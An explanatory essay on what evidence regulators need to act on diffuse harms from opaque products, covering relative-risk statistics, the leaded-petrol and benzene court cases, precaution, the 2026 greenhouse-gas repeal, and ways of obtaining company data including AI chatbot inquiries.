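# What evidence regulators need before acting on diffuse harms from opaque systems

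## Diffuse harms, opaque systems and standards of evidence

A diffuse harm affects very many people, usually only slightly, and shows up in population statistics but can rarely be proved in any one person. Leaded petrol is a standard example. *Regulation Works*, a 2026 essay on the history of industrial hazards, points out that the lead lowered the IQs of a generation of children, yet no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury. People have since suspected hormone-disrupting chemicals, gambling machines, social media and AI systems of causing similar harm.

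Diffuse harms are hardest to regulate when the product is also an opaque system, meaning that outsiders cannot trace how it causes harm. The regulator must then decide with incomplete knowledge, and the law sets how much it must know before acting. An evidence standard defines what someone must show before a regulator may act: the kind of harm, how certain it must be, what kind of evidence is needed and who must provide it. A standard that works well for a car crash, where the cause is obvious, can work very poorly for a diffuse harm.

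### A loss that no single victim can prove

Suppose 10 million people use a product that raises their risk of some illness from 5% to 6%. Then 600,000 of them fall ill instead of 500,000, so the product causes 100,000 extra cases.

Now take one of the 600,000. Nothing about this person's illness shows whether it is one of the extra cases or one of the half million that would have occurred anyway. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, describe the increase by the relative risk, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. In the example it is 6/5, or 1.2. The chance that this particular person would have stayed well without the product, if the product protects nobody, is the share of extra cases among all cases:

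(6% − 5%) / 6% = 1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%

A civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, and 17% falls far short. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, describes how some courts have turned this standard into a rule about relative risk. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, more than half of the cases among exposed people are extra cases, so a relative risk above 2 can get a plaintiff's case to the jury. (The manual's 2025 edition keeps much of the older chapter, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.) In the example, the product would have to cause more than half a million extra cases before any victim could rely on the statistics alone.

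Green and colleagues note that, under this rule, a firm whose product less than doubles a risk may pay for none of the disease it causes, while a firm whose product slightly more than doubles the risk may pay for every case, including those its product did not cause. Judge Richard Posner and others have argued for damages in proportion to the probability that the product caused the disease. In the example, each of the 600,000 would then recover about 17% of their loss, and the firm would pay the equivalent of 100,000 cases. As of 2011, no court had adopted such a rule for toxic substances.

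The 17% figure assumes that the product causes the illness, which the statistical association does not establish by itself. Given that assumption, the probability that the product played some part is at least 17% and could be much higher. As Broadbent (2015) observes in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, an exposure can also cause illness in people who would have fallen ill anyway, for instance by acting before their genes do. When the relative risk is below 2, the statistics alone therefore don't settle whether causation is more likely than not, and a plaintiff who has to prove causation loses if that question remains unresolved.

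Evidence about the individual can help. A plaintiff who rules out other causes, such as a known genetic one, shrinks the pool of cases that would have happened anyway. But when the effect is small, the plaintiff has to rule out the causes of most of those cases. In the example, ruling out the causes of half of them would raise the figure from 17% to about 29%, and passing 50% would require ruling out the causes of more than four-fifths.

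"Small for each" also describes an average, which can hide large differences between users. Researchers would find a relative risk of 1.2 if the product did nothing to 95% of its users and raised the risk for the other 5% from 5% to 25%. If one of those 500,000 people became ill, there would be an 80% chance that the illness came from the product. Their lawsuits might well succeed if anyone could identify them, but with an opaque system usually nobody can.

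Increases of about this size do occur. Wigle and Lanphear (2005), in *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, cite a combined analysis of 17 studies in which people whose homes contained the radioactive gas radon, at the level where the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends action, had 24% more lung cancer. They also cite a 24% increase in bladder cancer among men whose drinking water contained more than a trace of chlorination by-products, which came to about seven extra cases per 1,000 men over a lifetime. Regulators usually call a risk negligible if it is one in 100,000 or less. If a patient from either group went to court with only these statistics, the probability that the exposure caused the cancer would be put at 19%.

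Lawyers separate general causation (whether a product can cause an illness) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular person's illness). A regulator needs to establish only general causation, as did the US states that sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s. According to *Regulation Works*, the companies had defeated individual smokers by arguing about each one's tolerance for risk. The states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers, and by 1998 forty-six of them had a settlement worth $206 billion over 25 years.

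The general question is also harder to answer when the effect is small. Smokers in the classic British studies died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Green and colleagues say it is extremely hard to imagine a bias or a hidden third factor that could account for such a ratio. Either could much more easily account for a ratio of 1.2. Some epidemiologists want a relative risk of 2 or even 3 before they take an association from observational data seriously, and a regulator who followed them would never act on most diffuse harms.

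### Two sources of opacity

Outsiders may be unable to trace a harm because scientists do not know how it comes about, because the maker keeps the data private, or for both reasons.

The first condition is common in medicine. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* (2005), a draft summary of US injury law, contrasts a broken leg after a collision with a disease that appears years after an exposure, where the bodily changes in between are complicated and hard to observe, and the known causes may explain only a fraction of cases. Animal experiments fill the gap imperfectly, and regulators who rely on them can get a risk wrong even when nobody conceals anything. Wigle and Lanphear note that lead, methylmercury and the industrial chemicals called PCBs damage the developing human nervous system at intakes roughly a thousand times lower than rodent data had predicted.

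A 1950 study linked smoking to lung cancer. Within four years, American tobacco manufacturers had set up a research committee that called the evidence inconclusive through its scientists and press releases. Internal documents later showed that company executives had understood the danger long before the public did.

The remedy for missing evidence depends on why it is missing. Filling a gap in the science requires research, which takes years and may fail, but if a company is withholding evidence, a legislature can order it to hand over its files. In practice the two problems overlap, because a company that never carries out a study has nothing to withhold. A law that compels disclosure but not testing gives companies a reason not to study whether their systems cause harm.

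### The four parts of an evidence standard

People who argue over whether there is "enough evidence" to regulate are often arguing about different things, such as what harm must be shown. In an injury suit, plaintiffs must show that they themselves are ill. A statute can require less of a regulator. Under an endangerment standard, for example, a significant risk of harm is enough, without proof that harm has occurred.

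The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. The legal standard of "more likely than not" and the scientist's 5% significance level measure different things. The 5% level limits how often a statistical test will raise a false alarm when there is no effect. It does not give the probability that a particular effect is real, and Green and colleagues list confusing the two as a common error among lawyers, judges and academics. Lawyers who compare the legal standard with the 5% level tend to conclude that science is far stricter, and Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, describes the same impression among judges. But a result that misses significance can still be more likely true than false. How sure a regulator should be depends partly on the consequences of wrongly acting and of wrongly failing to act.

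The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. In US injury law, it normally rests on the plaintiff. The American Law Institute's draft moves it to the defendants in one situation, where several of them wrongfully exposed the plaintiff to a risk, at least one caused the harm, and the plaintiff cannot reasonably be expected to prove which. The burden often decides the outcome for diffuse harms because studies of them are usually weak. For the product that raises the rate of harm from 5% to 6%, a study comparing 1,000 users with 1,000 non-users would miss the effect about five times in six by the usual significance test. A four-in-five chance of finding it requires about 8,000 people in each group. If the smaller study finds no effect, the product stays on sale when the regulator has the burden, but the study is too weak to clear the product when the maker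 has it.

Some US courts have accepted only epidemiological studies as reliable proof that a substance caused a disease. *Scientific Uncertainty and Causation* (2001) records numerous objections to this practice. Most courts do not require such studies, and the American Law Institute thinks they are right, because the studies are expensive and slow, and a valid study of a disease with a long latency is impossible until the disease has appeared. A rule that admitted only randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to an exposure at random, would exclude even more evidence, because researchers may not knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful.

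### Knowing that and knowing how

The death rate in Florida is about three times that in Alaska because Florida's population is much older, not because living there kills people. Green and colleagues use this example to distinguish an association, which is two things occurring together, from a causal effect, which is the difference an exposure makes to an outcome. The causal effect of a product is what would change if people stopped using it.

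Knowing that an exposure causes an effect is different from knowing the mechanism, the chain of steps by which it does so. The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who co-wrote the smoking studies, made this distinction in an often-cited lecture, *The environment and disease* (1965). He held that the decisive question for preventive medicine is whether changing some feature of the environment will change how often the unwanted event happens. How the change exerts its influence "may call for a great deal of research". A regulator who knows that a product causes illness can reduce the illness by restricting the product, even before anyone knows how the product causes it.

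Evidence about mechanisms and evidence of associations can support each other. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) distinguishes toxicology, much of which looks for mechanisms in animals and cells, from epidemiology, which looks for associations in human populations. A known mechanism strengthens the case that an association is causal, and an association in people does the same for the claim that an effect in rats is relevant to humans.

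### Precaution and the demand for a mechanism

Precautionary action is regulation that a government adopts while the harm or its cause is still scientifically uncertain. States understand the principle behind it differently, as IISD's *The Precautionary Principle* acknowledges, but two versions cover most of the range of interpretations.

The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone action. Its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The rule still allows delay for other reasons, such as cost. It generally leaves those who want action to justify it, and it does not settle how much evidence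 is needed to establish a "threat".

The strong form puts the burden of proof on a product's maker, who must show that the product is safe before regulators approve it. Medicines are the familiar example. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide and kept asking its manufacturer for more data. The drug was by then on sale in 46 countries, where it caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children or more. Wigle and Lanphear want something close to this for environmental chemicals, with thorough toxicity testing before anyone may sell them. But nobody can prove the complete absence of harm. A maker who had to rule out even a one-point rise in a common illness would need very large studies, and the public would go without the product in the meantime, even if it were useful.

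Some argue, against both forms, that a regulator should wait for a demonstrated mechanism. There is a serious case for this demand, although companies with something to hide have also found it convenient. When an association is weak, every observational study of it may share the same hidden flaw, so that ten studies prove little more than one. Evidence of a mechanism comes from other methods with other flaws, and it also helps in judging whether an effect will hold up elsewhere. Hill ran the first randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis and got a positive result. But *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of the evidence on face masks, recounts that he did not regard the drug's effectiveness as established, because what bacteriologists knew about drug resistance was evidence against it. A regulator who knows the mechanism can also change only the feature of a product that does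 the damage. Some official-style assessments have adopted the demand. *Public health and chronic low chlordecone exposure in Guadeloupe, Part 1* (2016), on a pesticide, used human studies to estimate risks only for effects whose mode of action was known.

Hill listed biological plausibility among nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal, but wrote that none of them "can be required as a sine qua non". Requiring a plausible mechanism before regulating opaque systems would also be perverse, because the less outsiders understood about a product, the safer it would be from regulation.

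A regulator that suspects a diffuse harm first checks what the law requires it to show, then obtains the evidence, much of which the company may hold. Next it has to establish whether there is a causal effect, decide whether to require evidence of a mechanism, and weigh conflicting studies. Only then can it choose a measure and judge whether its proof is sufficient, given the consequences of a mistake.

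## What the law requires to be shown, and the case of leaded petrol

A regulator's power to act usually rests on a short phrase in a statute, and a lawsuit may depend on how judges read it. In 1970 the US Congress authorised the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA used this power in 1973 to order cuts in the lead content of petrol, and additive makers and refiners sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), which explains at length what an endangerment standard requires.

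### One source of lead among several

Refiners began adding lead compounds to petrol in 1923 to raise its octane rating, which allows more efficient engines. By the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained them, and making the additives used more than 250,000 tons of lead a year. The manufacturers accepted that lead is poisonous in high doses, but disputed that lead from exhausts affected anyone's health enough to justify regulation.

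Most people took in more lead from food than from the air. EPA estimated that an adult ate 200 to 300 micrograms a day, of which about a tenth reached the bloodstream. Small children in old houses also ate flaking lead paint, the main cause of severe acute poisoning at that age. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but lead from petrol has the same effect in the blood as lead from food, so a doctor could not attribute a patient's poisoning to petrol. Researchers comparing whole populations also had trouble, because people's diets varied enough to hide the effect of lead in the air.

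In its 1972 proposal, EPA identified a concentration of lead in the air that, averaged over three months or longer, it considered risky enough to count as endangerment. Other government departments attacked the evidence, and in January 1973 EPA conceded that it was virtually impossible to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that would endanger health. It based its case instead on total exposure, arguing that many people already carried too much lead, that petrol added significantly to it, and that petrol was the easiest source to reduce. EPA issued the final rule in November 1973, after a court had given it 30 days to decide. The rule required refiners to cut the average lead content of all their petrol in steps over five years, to 0.5 grams per gallon.

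For this argument, EPA still needed a blood lead level that signalled danger. Symptoms of poisoning usually appeared at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and sometimes at 50 to 60. EPA adopted 40 as a "prudent" limit, following the US Public Health Service, which treated that level as a sign that someone had absorbed too much. A small share of adults exceeded it, as did perhaps a quarter of preschool children in substandard housing.

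EPA then had to show that lead from the air contributed significantly to these levels. Its staff calculated how much airborne lead would raise the blood lead of a "standard man" with an average diet to 40 micrograms, and found such concentrations in parts of the larger cities. In population studies, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood when researchers compared residents of the same metropolitan area, but not when they compared one area with another. EPA relied on the comparisons within areas because people in the same area had more similar diets. That was a sensible reason, though it also let the agency set aside the results that hurt its case. The best evidence came from two small laboratory experiments that controlled or accounted for what the volunteers ate. In both, a significant part of the lead in their blood came from the air, and the amounts were close to those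 EPA had calculated.

EPA also hypothesised that young children were swallowing lead from petrol by eating dirt. Lead from exhausts settled on the ground, and dust in the residential parts of cities averaged 1,636 parts per million of lead, compared with a normal range of 2 to 200. About half of all children between one and three eat things that are not food, including dirt.

### How the court read "will endanger"

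The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove as fact that leaded petrol "in and of itself" caused actual harm. In December 1974 a panel of the court set the rule aside, with one judge dissenting. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in 1976 by five votes to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, began with the ordinary meaning of "endanger". A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so he reasoned that a law against danger lets a regulator act before anyone is hurt. He concluded that EPA had been right to read "will endanger" as "presents a significant risk of harm".

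The majority found support in Section 108 of the same Act, under which EPA listed pollutants that have "an adverse effect on public health or welfare". It read those words as requiring actual harm. Listing a pollutant obliged EPA to set national air-quality standards within a year and the states to meet them, with health taking precedence over cost and over what current technology could achieve. The majority reasoned that Congress had wanted firm proof before imposing these duties, and had presumably meant something different when it chose a different word for fuel additives.

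Ethyl, one of the manufacturers, had a fallback position. Even if EPA did not have to prove actual harm, it should have to show that harm was probable. The D.C. Circuit rejected this as well, holding that danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity, so that a graver harm needs a lower probability. Wright called the relationship inversely proportional. If *p* is the probability of a harm and *H* its severity, the threshold is then a fixed value of

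*p* × *H*

If a 20% chance of some injury is enough to justify regulation, a 2% chance is enough for an injury ten times as bad. The court did not say how to measure severity or how high probability times severity must be to count as danger, so the formula guides reasoning about a case but does not decide it. It rules out a fixed requirement that harm be "more likely than not", a test that most victims of diffuse harms fail when they sue.

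The majority's main precedent was *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), from another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit. A mining company was discharging waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, from which several towns drew their drinking water. Asbestos workers who inhaled such fibres were known to be at risk, but the evidence that swallowing them caused cancer was inconclusive. The Eighth Circuit still held that the waste was "endangering the health or welfare of persons" under the water pollution statute, relying on what it called "an acceptable but unproved medical theory". Because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop instead of ordering it to stop at once. *Reserve Mining* gives the ruling on lead weaker support than it appears to, because the Eighth Circuit had borrowed much of its reading of "endangering" from the dissenting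 judge on the original lead panel.

The manufacturers' demand for proof that lead from petrol was harmful "in and of itself" failed because lead from different sources adds up in the blood. Suppose airborne lead alone would give someone a blood level of 30 micrograms, and food alone another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous by itself, but together they make 60, at which poisoning can appear. Under the manufacturers' test, no regulator could act against the lead in the air, and a similar test for food would prevent action on that source too. Wright compared measuring the effect of one source by itself to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill swallowed by someone attempting suicide. Many diffuse harms have several causes like this, and a law that requires each product to be dangerous by itself may leave a regulator unable to act on any of them.

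The court said it would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where the statute is precautionary and the science unsettled. EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully confirmed. It could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and it had to explain its reasoning. It did not need one decisive study, because many inconclusive studies that point the same way can together support a conclusion, provided they do not share a flaw. EPA's calculations, population studies and laboratory experiments had different weaknesses.

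The court also listed reasons why certainty was out of reach. Emissions had been at their current level for only 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet lived a whole life with them. Everyone breathed some lead, which left no unexposed group for comparison. And researchers could not decently speed things up by giving people large doses. (The manufacturers had also controlled much of the research for decades.)

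The ruling allowed EPA to act but did not require it to. The judges asked only whether the decision had a rational basis in a record of more than 10,000 pages, and they said they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on the same evidence. Later studies of lead and children's IQ bore out EPA's concern, but the court upheld EPA's decision without them.

### What the dissenters got right

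Judge Wilkey dissented in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, joined by two other judges. He argued that EPA had to identify a measurable increment of lead in the body that came from petrol, and show that this increment caused a significant health hazard, given everything else people absorbed. Otherwise, he argued, EPA could not claim that removing lead from petrol would make anyone much healthier. He called it "preposterous" to ignore the other sources of lead, but did not defend the manufacturers' arithmetic.

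This is a good point, and the majority's reasoning does not fully answer it. A source can add to a dangerous total and still be so small that removing it changes nothing. EPA had evidence on the first half of the test, because the laboratory experiments had measured the increment, but it had much less on the second half, since no study showed how much illness the increment caused.

Wilkey also rejected the distinction between actual and potential harm. Americans had burned leaded petrol for fifty years, and he thought the best evidence that it would hurt them would be that it already had. That argument would be persuasive if the harm were easy to see, but fifty years without proof of a diffuse harm may mean only that nobody could have detected it, for the reasons the majority had just given.

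Wilkey's objection to the procedure was stronger. Every government department that commented on EPA's first two scientific papers had criticised them. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare saw "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the general public. EPA then published a third paper, with new studies, on the same day as the final rule. A draft had circulated for less than six weeks, and by Wilkey's count only one company sent in a substantive critique. None of the departments that had criticised the earlier papers commented on it. The majority held that EPA had made the new information available in good time. But when a statute lets an agency act on inconclusive evidence, outside criticism is one of the few checks on how the agency interprets that evidence, and EPA gave its critics very little time to respond.

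The two sides disagreed most deeply about whether endangerment is a question of fact. The statute required EPA to consider "all relevant medical and scientific evidence" before acting. Wilkey took this to mean that the decision had to rest on such evidence alone. "All true risk assessment is based on facts and nothing else," he wrote, adding that professional gamblers would agree. The majority replied that the House of Representatives had passed a version of the Act requiring "specific findings" from the evidence, but Congress had dropped that requirement from the final text. Wilkey was right that the size of a risk has to come from evidence, but calling a risk significant also involves a value judgment, because no study can establish how much risk is too much.

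### How uncertain is too uncertain

Four years later, the US Supreme Court set a minimum for the evidence required under a different statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence of its effects at 10 parts per million and relied on a policy of treating no level of a carcinogen as safe. The Court rejected the new limit by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

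Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk of material harm to health. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, he wrote, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour that contained 2% benzene might well be. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific thought supported them.

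One in a thousand is the size of the risk to a worker, while "more likely than not" is how sure the agency must be that the risk is that large. An agency that is 60% sure of a one-in-a-thousand risk may act, even though any particular worker will almost certainly stay well. Many diffuse harms are at least that large. A product that raises the rate of an illness from 5% to 6% adds a risk of ten in a thousand, although Stevens was speaking of deaths. It is harder for a regulator to be sure enough, and one with nothing better than the unproved theory in *Reserve Mining* would probably fail.

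The European Union's courts set their own limit when applying the precautionary principle. In 1998 the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern, and the manufacturer challenged the ban in court.

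In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that a government may not restrict a product because of a purely hypothetical risk, one based on scientifically unverified conjecture, but it upheld the Council's ban. The available science had to support the risk adequately, but did not have to fully demonstrate that the risk was real or how large it was. The Council could also depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific weight. Unlike Stevens, the court named no probability, so a European regulator need not show that its concern is more likely right than wrong.

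Regulators also have less say than they once did over what a threshold means. The D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of "will endanger", and from 1984 the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide the best reading themselves. They still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially.

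The ruling on lead would probably have been the same without deference, because Wright argued mainly from the plain meaning of "endanger". Congress also endorsed his approach in 1977, when it rewrote the main thresholds in the Clean Air Act, including those for fuel additives and for Section 108, to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Regulators who work under vaguer or newer statutes have less protection. They can spend years collecting evidence to meet a threshold as they understand it, and then have a court interpret it differently.

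### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

An agency can also reinterpret a threshold to regulate less. In 2009 EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and it based its vehicle emission limits on that finding. In February 2026 it repealed the finding and the limits. EPA claims the repeal will save taxpayers more than $1.3 trillion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026).

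When EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued partly that climate science was too uncertain. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) points out that the final rule drops this argument and relies on what the law allows. Section 202(a) of the Act covers vehicle emissions that "cause, or contribute to" air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger health or welfare. EPA now reads it as limited to pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that act by warming the whole planet. EPA also reads the section as requiring that emissions from new American vehicles do enough damage on their own, and says their effect on the climate is negligible. It says it must weigh the cost and effectiveness of regulation before finding any endangerment, and it considers these limits costly and futile. Finally, it invokes the major questions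 doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

Kranz and colleagues think several of these arguments conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that EPA could refuse to regulate them only for reasons tied to the statute. The Court also described American vehicle emissions as a meaningful contribution to greenhouse gas concentrations, and observed that agencies usually "whittle away" at massive problems over time. EPA replies that the 2007 decision concerned only the Act's general definition of an air pollutant, and that *Loper Bright* and other later rulings require a narrower reading for this section.

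The argument about new vehicles closely resembles the one that the lead manufacturers lost. In both cases the objection is that a single source, judged alone, does too little harm to regulate. The statutory text supports this objection less than it did in 1976, because Section 202(a) now expressly includes emissions that only "contribute" to dangerous pollution. But the facts support it more, because petrol supplied about 90% of the lead in American air, whereas new American vehicles emit a small share of the world's greenhouse gases. Wilkey's question, whether removing the source would noticeably reduce the hazard, is therefore harder for a climate regulator to answer. But if every source had to pass his test separately, a harm with thousands of small sources could go unregulated however large it became.

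EPA's choice of legal grounds affects whether a later administration could reverse the repeal. Better evidence could justify reversing a repeal based on scientific doubt. But if the courts agree that the Act gives EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, Harvard's environmental and energy law programme expects that future administrations will be unable to regulate them under it. Giving EPA that authority would then require Congress to amend the law, however strong the evidence.

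Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on the day EPA published the repeal, and Massachusetts later led a large group of states and local governments in a separate suit. West Virginia, Kentucky and 23 other states asked to join on EPA's side. Some of the challengers have also asked EPA to reconsider, because it relied on technical analyses that it carried out after public comment had closed. Wilkey made a similar complaint about the third paper on lead. On 5 October 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It also refused to wait for EPA's answer on reconsideration, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. The court has not yet decided whether the repeal is lawful.

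The table sets out the thresholds in these cases, roughly from the most demanding to the least.

| Law | Wording or test | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, Section 108, as of 1970 | "has an adverse effect on public health or welfare" | Actual harm, as the D.C. Circuit read it in 1976 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, after the Benzene case | "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" | That a significant risk at current exposure is more likely than not |
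| Clean Air Act, Section 211 (fuel additives), as of 1970 | "will endanger the public health or welfare" | A significant risk of harm, counting other sources of exposure; the graver the harm, the lower the probability needed |
| Clean Air Act, Section 202(a), current text | "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" | On the 2009 reading, that the pollution as a whole may endanger people and that vehicles contribute to it; on EPA's 2026 reading, that new US vehicles do enough harm by themselves and that regulation is worth its cost |
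| EU precautionary principle, after *Pfizer Animal Health* | A risk that is more than hypothetical | Adequate scientific support, without full proof that the risk is real or how large it is |
| Federal Water Pollution Control Act, in *Reserve Mining* | "endangering the health or welfare of persons" | Potential harm; an acceptable but unproved medical theory was enough where the feared harm was cancer |

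## Obtaining evidence that the company holds

Even a low legal threshold calls for some evidence, and for about four decades most of the evidence on leaded petrol came from the companies that sold it. Much of it came from Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors hired in 1924 to investigate hazards at the plants making the lead additive. He became medical director of Ethyl, which made the additive, while also directing the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for him, financed most of his research, and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year from the university.

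### Kehoe's rule

In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether leaded petrol endangered the public. Workers making the additive had died, and the companies had suspended sales two weeks earlier. Kehoe promised that the companies would end sales permanently if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists", but said that nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". Later writers named this position the Kehoe rule. A hospital doctor at the conference proposed the opposite, that leaded petrol stay off the market until someone conclusively showed that it was not poisonous.

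Kehoe's rule puts the burden of proof on the critics, which can be reasonable if they can gather evidence. In 1925 they had very little. Most of the data at the conference came from the companies, or from government studies that the companies had sponsored. A publicly funded expert committee then investigated and found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol. It also warned that wider use might cause slow and less obvious disease, and urged that the research continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice to let the industry conduct and pay for further studies. Sales resumed in June 1926.

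Under this arrangement the companies had a strong reason not to find harm. They had promised to withdraw the product if their own research revealed a hazard, but they could go on selling it if the research revealed nothing. Nriagu adds that an industry with most of the information could always find some uncertainty in anyone else's study.

Kehoe could reach reassuring conclusions without falsifying anything. He held that lead was a natural part of the environment and that people excreted about as much as they took in, so he regarded the levels in typical Americans as normal. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this in 1965, arguing that typical levels were not natural. He estimated that the air had contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, compared with more than 1 microgram in the cities of his day. Caltech, his university, reports that he estimated Americans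 carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors.

Patterson could make this argument without Kehoe's data because he had his own baseline from geochemistry. Outsiders who study a social media platform or a chatbot rarely have an alternative to the company's data, because only the company has full records of what people saw and did.

### What companies submit voluntarily

A regulator can begin by asking for evidence. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that federal agencies received through 40 such consultations and requests for information on AI. The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, duplicates from mass campaigns and other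 unsuitable files. They used a language model to extract the citations, then sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many in comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, which are papers that had not yet passed peer review. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

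Scholars of regulation have worried that companies will swamp agencies with technical material, a tactic called information capture. Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in the comments. Just 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, but those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as firms.

The study counts citations, so it cannot show whether a comment used a source fairly, whether an official took any notice, or what evidence a company keeps to itself. A company may cite little because it knows little or because its best evidence is unpublished, and the public record looks the same either way. The researchers think that citing so little conflicts with the businesses' calls for "evidence-based policymaking". Whatever the reason, a regulator who relies on comments will mostly receive evidence that is already public.

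### Duties to test before selling

A regulator can instead impose a process rule, which requires a company to test, record, report or give access but does not limit the product itself. A process rule usually costs a company less than a ban and is easier to reverse, so a regulator can justify it on weaker evidence. It also supplies the evidence for deciding whether a stricter measure is necessary.

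The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has applied this approach since 2007 under the principle "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must normally register it and supply data on its hazards. The required tests become more demanding at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. These thresholds limit the cost for small producers and suit diffuse harms, because a slight risk matters more when more people are exposed.

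REACH leaves the testing to the companies, which do it themselves or pay a laboratory. To prevent a repeat of Kehoe's monopoly, the law prescribes test methods and laboratory standards, and the EU's chemicals agency must check at least a fifth of the files. The agency has often found important safety information missing.

US chemical regulation shows the problem with requiring a regulator to have evidence of harm before it can demand more. Under a 1976 statute, the EPA could require tests on a chemical already in use only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was substantial, and each requirement needed a slow rulemaking. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when its reviews began. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests. Legislatures should let regulators demand data on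 an opaque system when many people are exposed to it or when there is reasonable suspicion of harm.

### Orders to hand over data

A regulator can order a company to hand over data it already has. The US Federal Trade Commission can require companies to answer detailed questions about their business even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In December 2020 it sent such orders to nine social media and video companies, and in September 2025 it sent them to seven companies that offer AI chatbots as companions. But officials must know what to ask for and have the staff to analyse the answers. The commission's staff published their report on the 2020 orders in September 2024, almost four years later.

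Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets outside researchers obtain data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The project must concern "systemic risks", which include serious effects on people's physical and mental well-being. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that disclosure would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.

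So far, the best-known disputes have been about a simpler duty in the same article, to let researchers collect public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this too difficult. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. The procedure for non-public data opened only in October 2025, so it has had little more than a year to produce results. Those data matter more for diffuse harms because researchers need to know what each user saw and for how long.

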